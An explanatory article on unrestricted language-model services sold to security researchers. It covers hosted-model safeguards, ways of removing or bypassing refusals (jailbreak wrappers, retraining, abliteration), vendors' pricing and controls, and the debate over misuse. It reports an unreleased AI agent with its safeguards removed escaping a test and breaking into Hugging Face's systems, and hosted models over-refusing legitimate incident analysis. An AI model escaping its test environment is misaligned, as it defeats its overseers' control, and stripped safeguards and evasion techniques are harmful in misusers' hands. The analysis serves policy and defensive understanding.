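# Unrestricted language model services sold for security research, and their risks of misuse

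## What an unrestricted model service is and how it differs from an ordinary hosted model

An unrestricted model service gives users paid or free access to a language model that answers requests an ordinary commercial model would decline. A language model is a program that writes text and computer code in response to written requests. The companies that make the best-known models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse harmful requests. The operator of an unrestricted service has removed, weakened or bypassed those refusals. Like ChatGPT, the service is hosted, meaning that the model runs on the provider's computers and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface. Some operators are named companies that sell to security teams and researchers for work such as analysing malware and simulating attacks. Others advertise to criminals on hacking forums, messaging channels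 or the open web.

### One request, two uses

Suppose a software maker announces a serious flaw in a widely used file-transfer program and releases a fix. A hospital's security engineer asks a language model for a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows the flaw working, to check whether the hospital's own server is exposed and whether the fix worked. A thief asks for the same program to use against the many organisations that will not install the fix for weeks. The two requests and the model's answers to them can be identical.

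This is dual use, meaning that the same help serves legitimate and harmful purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classes exploit development as high-risk dual use. It says that context separates the honest case from the harmful one: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Milder requests raise the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a person who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The person could be planning a repair or a break-in, and the word "my" doesn't prove that the code is theirs.

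*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can reliably deduce intent from a request alone, since a malicious user has good reason to hide it. Models still respond to stated intent. Three leading models refused a task on a company's cloud storage when the request began with one opening line and carried it out when it began with another, although the requested actions were identical.

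The text of a request does show roughly how much damage an answer could do. Linder and colleagues grade requests by how much of an attack the answer would complete. A scan of private code for common flaws gives an attacker little. The same scan plus a working exploit gives him a main component, and a search for victims with an automatic launch gives him nearly the whole attack. But the text doesn't show who is asking, which matters most for requests in the middle of that scale, such as the hospital's.

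A user who states that they have permission may still be refused, because an attacker could make the same claim. For *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 150 real questions from a public security forum. In one, a person who claimed to be testing their own website asked how to test it against password guessing from many sources at once. The experts who labelled the questions still marked this one as a request to refuse. In the tests reported in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused requests that stated authorisation more often than requests that didn't.

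Permission matters so much because professional security testing consists of attacks. In a penetration test, a system's owner has people try to break into it and report the results. The glossary entry *penetration testing*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes testers using "the same tools and techniques used by actual attackers", and the British definition in NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* is nearly identical. A red team acts as an attacker against an organisation's defences as a whole. IADC Lexicon's *Red Team* defines it as a group that must be "authorized and organized" for the purpose.

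Actions that are legal in a security test become a crime without the system owner's consent. Most of the computer offences in section 1030 of the U.S. Code's criminal title involve access or damage "without authorization". Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies only if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Consent is normally set out in an agreement between the tester and the owner, which the language model cannot check. Some honest researchers also look for flaws in other people's systems without such an agreement so they can report them, and the law protects them less than they want. The Record quoted Jen Ellis, an adviser to the British government, who called a planned protection "much narrower" than researchers had hoped.

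### The safeguards on an ordinary hosted model

A company that offers a model to the public can't check the agreement either, so it combines several partial protections. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describe broadly the same combination.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model before release until it tends to decline requests that resemble harmful ones. This tendency is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so it remains wherever the model runs. But the model normally has only the conversation to judge from, with no independent evidence of who employs the customer or whether the owner of the system being tested has consented. Users can also bypass the training with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.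 In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Developers also use filters, separate programs they call classifiers, to check incoming requests and outgoing answers. Because a filter examines the answer itself, it can catch harmful material even after a jailbreak has made the model produce it. Anthropic's filters can stop a reply or add instructions that redirect the model. The customer may not see a refusal, and according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the reply may take longer than usual or never appear.

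Yang and colleagues count such blocks separately from refusals in the model's own words. On high-risk questions, GPT-5.6 Sol stood out for blocks by its provider, while MiniMax M2.5 split between refusing and complying. Counting only refusals would have missed much of what restrained Sol. The distinction also matters for unrestricted services, because a filter runs on the provider's computers, so someone who obtains the model's parameters does not get the filter with them.

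Filters, like refusal training, work from text, so their designers have to decide how much legitimate work to block. Anthropic sets what it calls a safety margin, within which its filters block requests that are probably harmless, and it widened that margin for its model Fable 5. The results can be inconsistent. Anthropic lists taking malware apart to see how it works among the benign uses of Fable 5, but its October 2026 help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, warns that filters on its generally available models may interrupt malware analysis.

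Account monitoring draws on a longer record than a single request, which gives the provider some evidence about the customer. Linder and colleagues point out that an attacker can split an attack into many small requests that each look harmless, so checks on single requests will tend to pass them. Anthropic summarizes conversations and searches the summaries for misuse that is visible only across many of them. It can then warn the account holder or close the account. OpenAI applies stricter refusal rules to accounts it judges to be higher risk.

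Monitoring requires records, but some business customers have zero retention, meaning the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can also block individual requests from those customers. Anthropic requires most members of its programme for vetted security professionals to allow data retention so that it can watch for misuse. Even with full records, a provider can't track an exploit once the customer has copied it elsewhere.

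The last layer is the terms of use, where the requirement for permission first appears in writing. OpenAI forbids dual-use work "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A contract doesn't by itself reveal violations, but it gives the provider grounds to close an account, and it restrains customers who care about keeping their word or their access.

Ordinary hosted models are still useful to defenders. Anthropic's list of what any customer can still do includes reviewing code, fixing known flaws and searching one's own source code for flaws. When Yang and colleagues put 50 ambiguous questions directly to eight hosted models, the models complied fully in 75.3% of cases. Restrictions interfere most with work like the hospital's exploit. *Path to Astra* says that its extra checks will sometimes stop legitimate defensive work, and *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes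 that filters block proof-of-concept exploits for everyone except authorised users.

### Four ways to build a service that does not refuse

An operator who wants to sell a model without refusals can use another company's hosted model or start from an open-weight one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and change it. This choice determines which safeguards remain and who could still intervene.

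A wrapper passes each customer's request to another company's model, often with a jailbreak added. When the jailbreak works, it gets past the model's refusal training without removing it, but the lab's filters and monitoring still operate on the traffic. The lab may see all of the wrapper's customers as one account, which hides individual misusers but puts the whole service at risk of being cut off. Under OpenAI's API rules, OpenAI can respond to suspicious traffic by blocking a single end user if the organisation supplies an identifier for each user. If it supplies none, OpenAI can block the whole organisation. A lab can also strengthen its safeguards until the jailbreak stops working.

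Labs' terms tightly restrict this kind of resale, even by resellers that have passed a background check. OpenAI's Trusted Access program reduces refusals for vetted defenders but does not let them extend that access to outside customers. Anthropic requires its vetted users to get separate approval before serving clients, and as of October 2026 it was not yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves.

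An operator can retrain an open-weight model without involving the lab that developed it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, distinguish training on harmful material from training on material that contains no refusals. Both produce a model that complies with requests the original would refuse. The developer's filters and monitoring are also absent, because they run on the developer's computers and are not distributed with the parameters. Only the licence still restricts use, and operators often ignore it. Lin and colleagues examined web applications built on uncensored models and found that at least 25.5% of the open models behind them were being used in violation of their licences.

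The original developer cannot shut the model off and, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), has no idea how people are using it. The operator of the service can still intervene, as can any company that rents computers to the operator. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, could take down an altered model. According to Lin and colleagues, it acts only when users report one, and a takedown does not remove the copies people already have.

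Abliteration achieves the same result with less effort, by editing an open-weight model's parameters so that it stops refusing. It grew out of a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal activity governs refusal. Their result suggests that refusal training leaves a model's harmful knowledge intact and adds a tendency to refuse that can be removed. The technique has since spread well beyond specialists. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Like a retrained model, an abliterated one runs without refusals or the developer's filters and monitoring, so it is up to the service's operator and the companies that supply it to intervene.

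The remaining way to build such a service is with a model trained for offensive security work. The developer adds training in how attacks work and may never teach the model to refuse requests about them. WhiteRabbitNeo, for example, is marketed to security teams, but Cisco's threat research group, Talos, found that it is also popular with criminals. A developer that publishes the model's parameters gives up control, as with any open-weight model, while one that keeps them private can filter and monitor use and ban customers like any other host. OpenAI keeps this control over its specialist model GPT-6 Cyber, which requires separate approval for customers and still has automated safeguards. This is verified access, in which the provider refuses fewer requests from customers whose identity and purpose it has checked but keeps most of the other layers of protection.

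The seller of an altered open-weight model also has the technical means to filter out the worst requests, keep logs, ban misusers and demand proof that the owner of the system being tested has given permission. If it does none of this, or promises zero retention and adds no checks of its own, probably nobody will notice misuse until a victim does. A wrapper's requests still go to a lab, which can apply its own checks whether or not the wrapper's operator wants them. When an abliterated model runs on rented computers, the only other company involved may be a hosting provider that never looks at the traffic.

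### Jailbroken, uncensored and unrestricted

Sellers use these three words as if they were interchangeable, and the differences affect what a customer is buying.

"Jailbroken" properly describes a model that still has its safeguards but has failed to apply them. A jailbreak doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model will refuse the same requests as before in a new conversation without the jailbreak. The jailbreak may also stop working next month.

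"Uncensored" is a claim about the model itself. Lin and colleagues use the word for any model without proper filtering and ethical safeguards, including some that nobody altered. Their most downloaded example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has over 19 million downloads and no moderation mechanisms. Counts of uncensored models vary widely, partly because sources define them differently. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 among the 17,104 models they mapped on Hugging Face. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) draws on 8,608 repositories of models with modified safety behaviour, and Michigan Public's figure of 6,000 covers only abliteration.

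A seller that calls its service "unrestricted" is making a promise about the service, which could be built in any of the four ways. Customers can't tell from the word whether the operator keeps logs, bans anyone or has terms of use, and security teams can't tell where their data goes. If a team uploads a client's malware sample to a wrapper, the sample also goes to a second company, which may be monitoring the traffic and can close the account in the middle of the job.

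## What the services for security researchers offer, charge and ask of customers

Companies that openly sell unrestricted models to security teams set very different terms. In May 2026, one required an account, charged $20 for a month's access, and did not store what customers wrote. Another releases its unrestricted model only to businesses that sign a contract.

### Pingu Unchained

Audn.ai, a company that tests AI voice agents by simulating attacks on them, announced Pingu Unchained on the programming forum Hacker News in November 2025. The model has 120 billion parameters and is based on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model that OpenAI released earlier that year. Audn.ai runs its own altered copy, so any control over customers is up to the company.

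Audn.ai offered the model to security researchers and red teams for work that ordinary models often refuse. Its examples included malware analysis, the study of social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) and tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read.

Visitors had to log in to use Audn.ai's model. They could try it for one day, and after that it cost at least $200 a month. A firm that bills clients for penetration tests could afford that more easily than a student or an unpaid bug hunter. Audn.ai kept a waitlist for deeper access, and people on it had to pass an identity check.

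Audn.ai also said that it logged every exchange and cryptographically signed the record. The signature is a short code computed from the record and a secret key. If somebody later changes the record, the code no longer matches, so an auditor can detect the change. A security firm could use the log to show a client or regulator exactly what it asked the model to do, and Audn.ai could use it as evidence against a customer who misused the service.

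However, a signature doesn't prove that the customer had permission to attack anything, and the log helps detect misuse only if somebody reads it. The operator could also omit an exchange from the log, unless each signature also covers the previous record. Honest customers face a risk too, because their clients' files and any unpublished flaws they describe stay in Audn.ai's log, where a thief might find them.

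Audn.ai's page promised checks on users' identities and organisations but also invited visitors to create an account instantly. Both could be true if the checks applied only to people on the waitlist for a different level of access, which would fit the Hacker News announcement. In that case, an ordinary $200 customer would have needed only to log in and pay.

### Abliteration's models and their advertised uses

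Abliteration, also known as Abliteration.ai, is a startup in Palo Alto, California, that began in 2025. It is named after the technique of editing refusals out of a model. It hosts its altered models itself and sells access to them. The copyright notice on its model page, *abliterated-model*, is in the name of Social Keyboard, Inc.

The first security use Abliteration advertises in *Build the cyber tooling other models refuse* is the hospital engineer's task: reproducing a known flaw in an isolated lab to check that a fix works before installing it. Several other uses are plainly defensive: taking malware apart, writing rules that help security software recognise an attack, investigating incidents and building training exercises. Abliteration also advertises working exploits, phishing messages and ways to move deeper into a network after a break-in. It presents these offensive uses as work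 for authorised red teams.

Security is only one of its markets. *The unrestricted LLM platform for high-risk industries* is also aimed at teams that moderate online platforms and developers who need training data for other models. The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, adds defence and government contractors. In March 2026 the site's main menu also had an entry for role-play.

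Abliteration accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming interfaces, so a developer can switch an existing program to it by changing the address the program calls and the access key. For example, a security team could switch if its current model keeps refusing requests from its automated malware analysis.

Abliteration released its best-known product, abliterated-model-large-v2, on August 31, 2026. It built the product from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese lab Z.ai had released earlier that month. According to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), GLM-5.3 suited the purpose because its licence allows commercial reuse and it ranks among the strongest open-weight models for coding and cybersecurity. Abliteration said that it had removed the refusals itself, but famesystems notes that nobody outside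 the company can verify this.

Other people had already published abliterated versions of GLM-5.3, so a customer with enough hardware could run one without paying Abliteration. The company mainly sells hosting, plus business features, and doesn't offer its own altered parameters for download. It says one of the first areas of strong demand was testing the AI agents that banks and other large firms deploy, for instance to see whether prompt injection can make an agent take actions its owner hasn't authorised.

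On October 23, 2026, Abliteration released a cheaper model, Abliterated Large Flash, built from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. It accepts images as well as text and can take in up to a million tokens at once. Tokens are the words or parts of words by which providers measure and price text. The company advertised the model to "product owners and defenders" (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*). Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Such a model would have been useful both to defenders checking their repairs and to attackers looking for unrepaired sites.

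### What Abliteration charges

The price of Abliteration's cheapest monthly plan doubled between January and May 2026, but the price per token fell. In January the company's home page listed monthly plans at $10 and $25. In March $10 bought roughly two million tokens, or about $5 per million. By May, according to the company's *Pricing* page, the monthly plans cost $20 and $50, and the $20 plan included about 6.7 million tokens, or $3 per million.

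Customers who didn't want a subscription could buy the same amounts in prepaid packs of $20, $50 or $100 that never expire. They could also try a free preview without a payment card, but it covered only about 500 tokens, less than a page of text. Pingu's $200 monthly minimum would have bought about 67 million tokens from Abliteration in May.

A larger model that Abliteration released in July cost $5 per million tokens for both requests and answers, according to modelcompare.dev's *Abliterated Model Large*. The prices of the GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek versions are unknown, though the company says the DeepSeek version costs less.

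### What Abliteration records, checks and refuses

By default, Abliteration doesn't store prompts or answers. It does keep token counts, timestamps and error codes, which its model page calls operational telemetry, for billing and to keep the service running. These records could show that an account was active during an attack, but not whether its owner was writing an exploit or summarising a report.

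For a legitimate security team, zero retention removes the risk that came with Pingu's logs, because clients' secrets don't stay on the provider's computers. But if a customer uses the model to commit a crime, investigators may find that the provider never stored any evidence, as famesystems points out. Enterprise customers that need records can arrange custom retention periods with Abliteration.

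As of September 2026, Abliteration didn't require standard identity verification, which the company considers a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse. Customers need an account and, beyond the free preview, a way to pay, but they don't have to show that anyone has authorised their work.

*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, Abliteration's models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. At the time, the models couldn't generate images or video. How Abliteration enforces the two exclusions is unknown. It may have kept some of the original model's refusals, or it may run a filter like those on ordinary hosted models.

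Neither exclusion covers computer crime or biology. The omission of computer crime is unsurprising, since the company advertises exploit writing. TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that Abliteration's AI had complied with one request for code to steal saved browser passwords and another about cultivating a dangerous pathogen.

### The Policy Gateway

Customers set any further limits themselves. Abliteration sells the Policy Gateway, which sits between the customer's software and the model and checks each request and answer against rules the customer has written. A bank that builds an internal assistant on Abliteration's model could use the gateway to limit what its employees can ask.

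The company's technical documentation, also titled *Policy Gateway*, describes four kinds of rule. The customer can require every message to contain at least one term from a list, or choose terms that trigger an action. The Gateway can remove personal data before a message reaches the model. It can also flag messages by topic, using categories from OpenAI's content-moderation system such as harassment and illicit activity. Depending on the rules, the Gateway then forwards the request unchanged, rewrites and forwards it, sends it to a person for review or refuses it. It can also replace the model's answer with a short summary.

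These rules work on text, so they share the weakness of other text-based safeguards. For example, a customer might allow exploit requests only if they contain the reference number of an approved penetration test. This would block an employee who didn't know the number, but anyone who knew it could add it to a request about a different target. The Gateway doesn't check with the target's owner.

Customers can also choose how strictly the Gateway enforces its rules. In "shadow" mode it lets everything through but records what it would have blocked. In "canary" mode it enforces the rules on a chosen percentage of requests, so two identical requests can get different results. Software teams commonly introduce changes this way because a badly written rule could otherwise stop a whole product from working.

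An automatic rollback feature serves the same purpose. If the share of blocked requests exceeds a threshold the customer sets, the Gateway temporarily stops enforcing the policy and only records its decisions. This protects a business from its own mistakes, but a burst of forbidden requests could also come from someone misusing the service or from a thief with a stolen access key. The rollback could then switch off the rules just when the customer needs them.

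The Gateway is a paid extra. In late April 2026, Abliteration's *Policy Gateway* page listed three plans at $300, $1,000 and $3,000 a month. Around May, the pricing page listed them at $600, $2,000 and $6,000. The plans also included more tokens. The cheapest went from 60 million to 200 million, so its price per million tokens fell from $5 to $3. At both rates, Gateway customers paid no more per token than ordinary customers, but they had to place a larger order. The cheapest Gateway plan, at $600, cost thirty times as much as the $20 plan.

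Gateway plans include 30 days of audit logs, and customers can send a record of each decision to their own monitoring systems. This probably explains how Abliteration can advertise both zero retention and "a full audit trail for legal and compliance review". The trail exists if the customer pays for it and keeps it. It can help a company discipline an employee who misuses the model. It helps much less when the customer misuses the model, because the customer writes the rules and can delete their own copies of the records.

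Abliteration also advises businesses on how to describe what they build. Its *Policy gateway backend guide (bring your own policy)* tells them to "Stop selling 'uncensored'" and sell controllable behaviour instead. The website that published the guide called itself an "Uncensored LLM API Platform".

### CAI, Cracken and WhiteRabbitNeo

Other companies sell a model together with security-testing tools. Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, makes CAI, a framework that connects a language model to more than 20 such tools. The model reads what one tool has found, decides which to run next and continues until it finishes or reaches a limit, so it can carry out much of a penetration test by itself. Starlog's *CAI* reports that the framework works with over 300 models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Those models keep their own safeguards when CAI calls them.

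Alias Robotics also offers its own model, alias1, which it trained for security work without refusals. Unlimited use costs €350 a month. A flat fee suits automated tests, which may try hundreds of variations of an attack before one succeeds. A community edition has a cap on tokens and lacks alias1's full capabilities. According to Starlog, Alias Robotics leaves it to users to get permission for their tests and obey the law. It is unknown whether the company checks users' identities.

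Cracken, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, separates its unrestricted model from the product that anyone can sign up for. It sold only under contract until 2026, when it opened a self-serve version of its security platform at $199 a month. The Next Web's *Cracken opens self-serve access to its AI-powered offensive cybersecurity platform* describes a service that maps an organisation's computers and other assets, finds ways an attacker could combine their weaknesses, and helps fix those weaknesses.

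The $199 version works only on the target that the customer has defined, requires approval before it does anything irreversible and logs everything. The target restriction can stop a test from spreading to another company's server, but it can't prove that the customer owns the target, and it is unclear whether Cracken asks for such proof. The company also limits self-serve sales by country. At launch, according to The Next Web, it accepted customers from the United States, Canada, Britain, Ukraine, the European Economic Area, Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan.

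Only enterprise customers can get Cracken's unrestricted model, Cracken Red, its more sensitive attack procedures, and the option to run the system on computers with no outside connection. Cracken says it set this limit because the tools are sensitive. A contract gives the seller time to find out who the buyer is, but Cracken's actual checks are not known.

Cracken includes controls in its cheapest product and offers the unrestricted model only to its largest customers. This is almost the reverse of Abliteration, which sells the unrestricted model to anyone with $20 and charges at least $600 a month for a plan with controls.

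WhiteRabbitNeo, the specialist model that Cisco Talos found to be popular with both criminals and security teams, is harder to compare with these services. Its developers have published versions as open weights, which people can run without an account and without a provider logging their use. The current terms of any hosted version are unknown.

### The services side by side

Each date in the first column applies to its whole row unless a cell gives another date. "Unknown" means the service's term is not established, so a service whose identity check is marked unknown may still have one.

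| Service and date | Base model | Price | Login | Identity check | Logging | Stated exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pingu Unchained (November 2025) | GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | From $200 a month after a one-day trial | Required | For waitlisted deeper access; unclear for ordinary accounts | Signed log of every exchange | Unknown |
| Abliteration, standard model (May 2026) | Unknown | $20 or $50 a month, or prepaid packs from $20 | Account required; no card for the free preview | No standard check (September 2026) | Prompts and answers not stored by default; usage data kept (March 2026) | Text describing child sexual abuse; self-harm (September 2026) |
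| Abliteration, large-v2 (August–September 2026) | GLM-5.3 | Unknown | Account required | No standard check | Prompts and answers not stored; usage data kept | Text describing child sexual abuse; self-harm |
| Abliteration, Large Flash (October 2026) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | Unknown, but below large-v2 | Account required | No standard check (September 2026) | Prompts and answers not stored | Text describing child sexual abuse; self-harm (September 2026) |
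| CAI with alias1 (undated) | Unknown | €350 a month for unlimited use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cracken, self-serve platform (2026) | Unknown; excludes Cracken Red | From $199 a month | Account required | Unknown | Full audit log | Irreversible actions without approval; work outside the defined target |
| Cracken Red (2026) | Unknown | By enterprise contract | Unknown | Unknown, beyond the need for a contract | Unknown | Unknown |
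| WhiteRabbitNeo, hosted (December 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

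## The providers' case that defenders need a model that does not refuse

Abliteration, Audn.ai and others give five main reasons for favouring models without refusals. Audn.ai and Abliteration also argue that logs or customers' own rules can control misuse in place of refusals. Someone could accept some of these claims and reject others, for example by agreeing that refusals hamper a hospital's security engineer but still objecting to the sale of exploit code to anyone who pays $20.

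### Refusals block lawful work

Security testers and criminals describe their work in much the same words. Abliteration's guide *AI for legitimate penetration testing without hacking filters* (2026) says this overlap is why authorised tests get blocked. The company's sales page for security teams, *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, adds that refusals disrupt automated work. If a program sends a model thousands of scan results overnight and the model refuses to process some of them, the team's report will be incomplete. The company running the model can also change its filters and break a process that worked the day before.

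People who aren't selling an alternative have made these complaints too. Wright reported that after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology.

The best-documented case is from Hugging Face, where an AI agent broke into the company's systems over a weekend in July 2026. Staff used language models to reconstruct what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried hosted models, but these blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

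Refusals can obstruct a defender in the middle of an emergency, but Hugging Face got around them without an unrestricted service. It ran Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, not an abliterated copy, on Hugging Face computers, which kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another company. A hosted unrestricted service would have received those credentials. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

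A service without refusals is justified only if blocks on lawful work are common and hard to avoid by rewording the request or trying another model. One incident can't establish that blocks are common or that they are hard to avoid.

### Attackers already have unrestricted models

Security Boulevard's *What is an Uncensored Model and Why Do I Need It*, published in January 2025, argues that criminals can already get uncensored models on the dark web, so the people defending against them need such models too. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that attackers don't need a jailbreak, because they can choose an open-weight model that seldom refuses. When AI companies banned state-sponsored hackers from their hosted models, the hackers moved to models on their own computers. On this view, refusals mainly slow down people who follow the rules.

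The Hugging Face attack seems to support only part of the providers' case. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, said in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that the attacking agent had "zero usage restrictions" while the defenders' models blocked them. The attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model, which no criminal could have bought. OpenAI had deliberately removed its safeguards for a test, and the model escaped from that test. The attack shows what a strong model can do without safeguards, but not that criminals have one as strong.

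The argument holds only if attackers can use models about as capable as the ones that refuse their requests. In the May 2026 NPR report carried by Michigan Public, security researchers said that companies using the best closed models to find and fix flaws might still have an edge over attackers using open-weight ones. But after the July attack, Talos judged that open-weight models had closed most of the gap in reasoning. Refusals on the leading hosted models hinder attackers only to the extent that those models are still better than the ones attackers can use for free.

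### The laboratories' programmes leave small firms out

OpenAI and Anthropic refuse fewer requests from customers they have vetted, so a defender whose work keeps getting blocked could apply to them. In June 2026, dk1891 argued in *Show HN*, a Hacker News post, that this arrangement leaves smaller companies exposed. The post announced a penetration-testing model that the startup Cosine had trained on a decade of capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems. According to dk1891, the laboratories' cyber models are "gated for enterprises", and the worst outcome would be one where "only the adversaries have access".

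Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration, makes a more political version of this argument. He told NPR that giving unrestricted models only to the powerful "will lock in power structure forever".

Cosine's complaint depends on whether the programmes turn away small firms that could show a legitimate need. If they do, the laboratories could fix the problem by admitting more of these firms. That wouldn't justify selling access to anyone without a check, and Cosine itself doesn't sell unchecked access to everything. Anyone can install its tool and scan their own code, free up to two million tokens, but the company restricts the mode that runs exploits against a live system.

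The post asked readers how Cosine should decide who gets that mode. One option was domain verification, in which customers prove they control a website, for instance by adding a code to its settings. The user dk1891 pointed out that this proves control "but not necessarily permission". An employee who runs a company's website could pass the check even if the company had never agreed to a test.

### Defenders need to reproduce attacks

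Some defences are hard to test without attacking them. Suppose a bank answers customers' calls with an AI voice agent and wants to know whether a con artist could talk the agent into revealing a customer's balance. An ordinary model may refuse to play the con artist. A human tester can play the part, but a model could try thousands of variations in the time a person makes a few dozen calls.

Audn.ai sells tests of this kind. Its founder, Ozkan, explains in *Why do we need AI to say "Sorry, I can't help with that"* that Pingu Unchained powers the attacks. Abliteration's co-founder Devon argues similarly in SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* that defenders who can model criminals' behaviour can "move as fast as possible". Security Boulevard also suggests studying uncensored models to anticipate attacks that nobody has yet carried out.

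The providers' argument works only if testers can't get the behaviour they need another way. Testers could replay recorded attacks or write new ones themselves. According to SC Media, some security firms prefer to fine-tune existing models, which means training them further for a particular job. Fine-tuning takes time and skill, so a small team could still find a ready-made service useful.

A model also has to be good at the attacks it agrees to attempt. Abliteration has advertised that its model refused only 3 of 100 requests in a test of harmful behaviours, but that result measures willingness and gives little indication of how closely the model's attacks resemble those of a capable criminal. A voice agent that resists clumsy attempts at fraud may still be fooled by a skilled con artist.

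### A model is a tool, and its user is responsible

Weidmann told NPR that criminals' use of AI models is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He also objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone else may ask. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), which reports on the spread of models that do not refuse, quotes him as saying that removing refusals simply "turns a model into an answering machine".

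In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng compares a model to a hammer, which helps or harms mostly depending on how someone uses it. But Ng still wants models to refuse requests for clearly criminal acts. Abliteration also sets limits, excluding descriptions of child sexual abuse and self-harm.

The comparison with a hammer assumes that the model adds nothing to the user's intentions, which Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, disputes. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, and he worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact.

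Holding users responsible also requires finding them, which is harder if the provider never stores their prompts. The hammer analogy suits Weidmann's own product, Heretic, better than a hosted service. People run Heretic on their own computers, where he, like the maker of a hammer, can't intervene. A company that hosts a model handles every request and can cut off one customer while serving the rest.

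### Logs and customers' rules instead of refusals

Audn.ai argues that an unrestricted service can address misuse through auditing. The model answers every request, so honest testers get help immediately, and the provider keeps a signed record that serves as evidence if a customer is dishonest. This has an advantage over refusal because an auditor can later examine the testing contract, the target and what the customer did with the answer, while a refusal relies on a guess made within seconds from the text alone.

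But for logs to replace refusals, somebody has to review them, link the account to a real person and act in time to limit the damage. The customer also needs something to lose. A consultancy with a reputation and clients has good reason to avoid leaving a record of a crime, but a thief who signed up with a false name and a stolen card has much less. Ozkan wrote that he was a single founder and had "tried my best" to keep Pingu within security testing. One person can't read many customers' conversations, so software would have to do most of the review, and it would again have to judge intent from text.

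Abliteration argues that the customer should set the rules. Its home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, describes the service as "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." According to the company's *LLM Guardrails*, the aim is to make refusals precise and open to review, "not to remove" them. A bank knows which systems it owns, which tests it has approved and which employees are running them, information that an AI laboratory usually lacks. Cisco Talos likewise argues that a security team's own organisation should control the safeguards on its models.

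The premise is that the customer wants to prevent misuse. That is true of a bank worried about a rogue employee, but not of a criminal who buys access for himself. The criminal would be breaking Abliteration's terms, which require "explicit written authorization" for any target. The company says it investigates abuse and can suspend accounts, though without stored prompts it would have little evidence.

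### Little help to attackers, much help to defenders

Sellers can argue that their services are safe to sell because attackers already have unrestricted models, so one more makes little difference. This argument conflicts with their advertising, in which they claim that the service makes a great difference. Abliteration, for example, promoted its GLM-5.3 product as doing work that "other models refuse to do", with the original model's reasoning and coding ability intact.

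A criminal who opens an account gets the same answers as a security team. If the service is much better than the alternatives, it could help him a great deal. If free alternatives are nearly as good, he gains little, and so does a security team that can use them. The existence of other unrestricted models therefore supports selling a new one only if it is not substantially stronger, cheaper or easier to use than those attackers already have.

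The providers' best reply is that defenders gain more because they lack the alternatives that criminals use. Talos says of models that don't refuse, "Most defenders don't have that option." A criminal can work through a stolen account or buy from an anonymous seller on a hacking forum. A hospital can't do that without risking its patients' data and its legal position. It could run an open-weight model itself, but Talos notes that buying the processors can take months and that most security teams lack the skills to operate them. A hosted service from a named company could help such a hospital a lot, while an established criminal gang with its own model would gain almost nothing from it.

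That is a good answer when the customers are hospitals and established gangs, but some defenders have more options than a hospital, and some attackers have fewer than a gang. Talos points to hosting companies such as Baseten and Together AI, which let customers bring their own model and don't add refusals, although dedicated capacity is often scarce. A novice attacker without expensive hardware or technical help faces the same obstacles as the hospital, and a $20 service removes them for both. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made a related point about Hugging Face, telling Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that distributing altered models to everyone is different.

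It is getting easier to run an unrestricted model without a paid service. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now remove a model's refusals and run it. That reduces what a paid service adds for both a novice and a defender such as a hospital. But a cheap laptop can't run the largest open-weight models, so a service that hosts one still offers both users an advantage.

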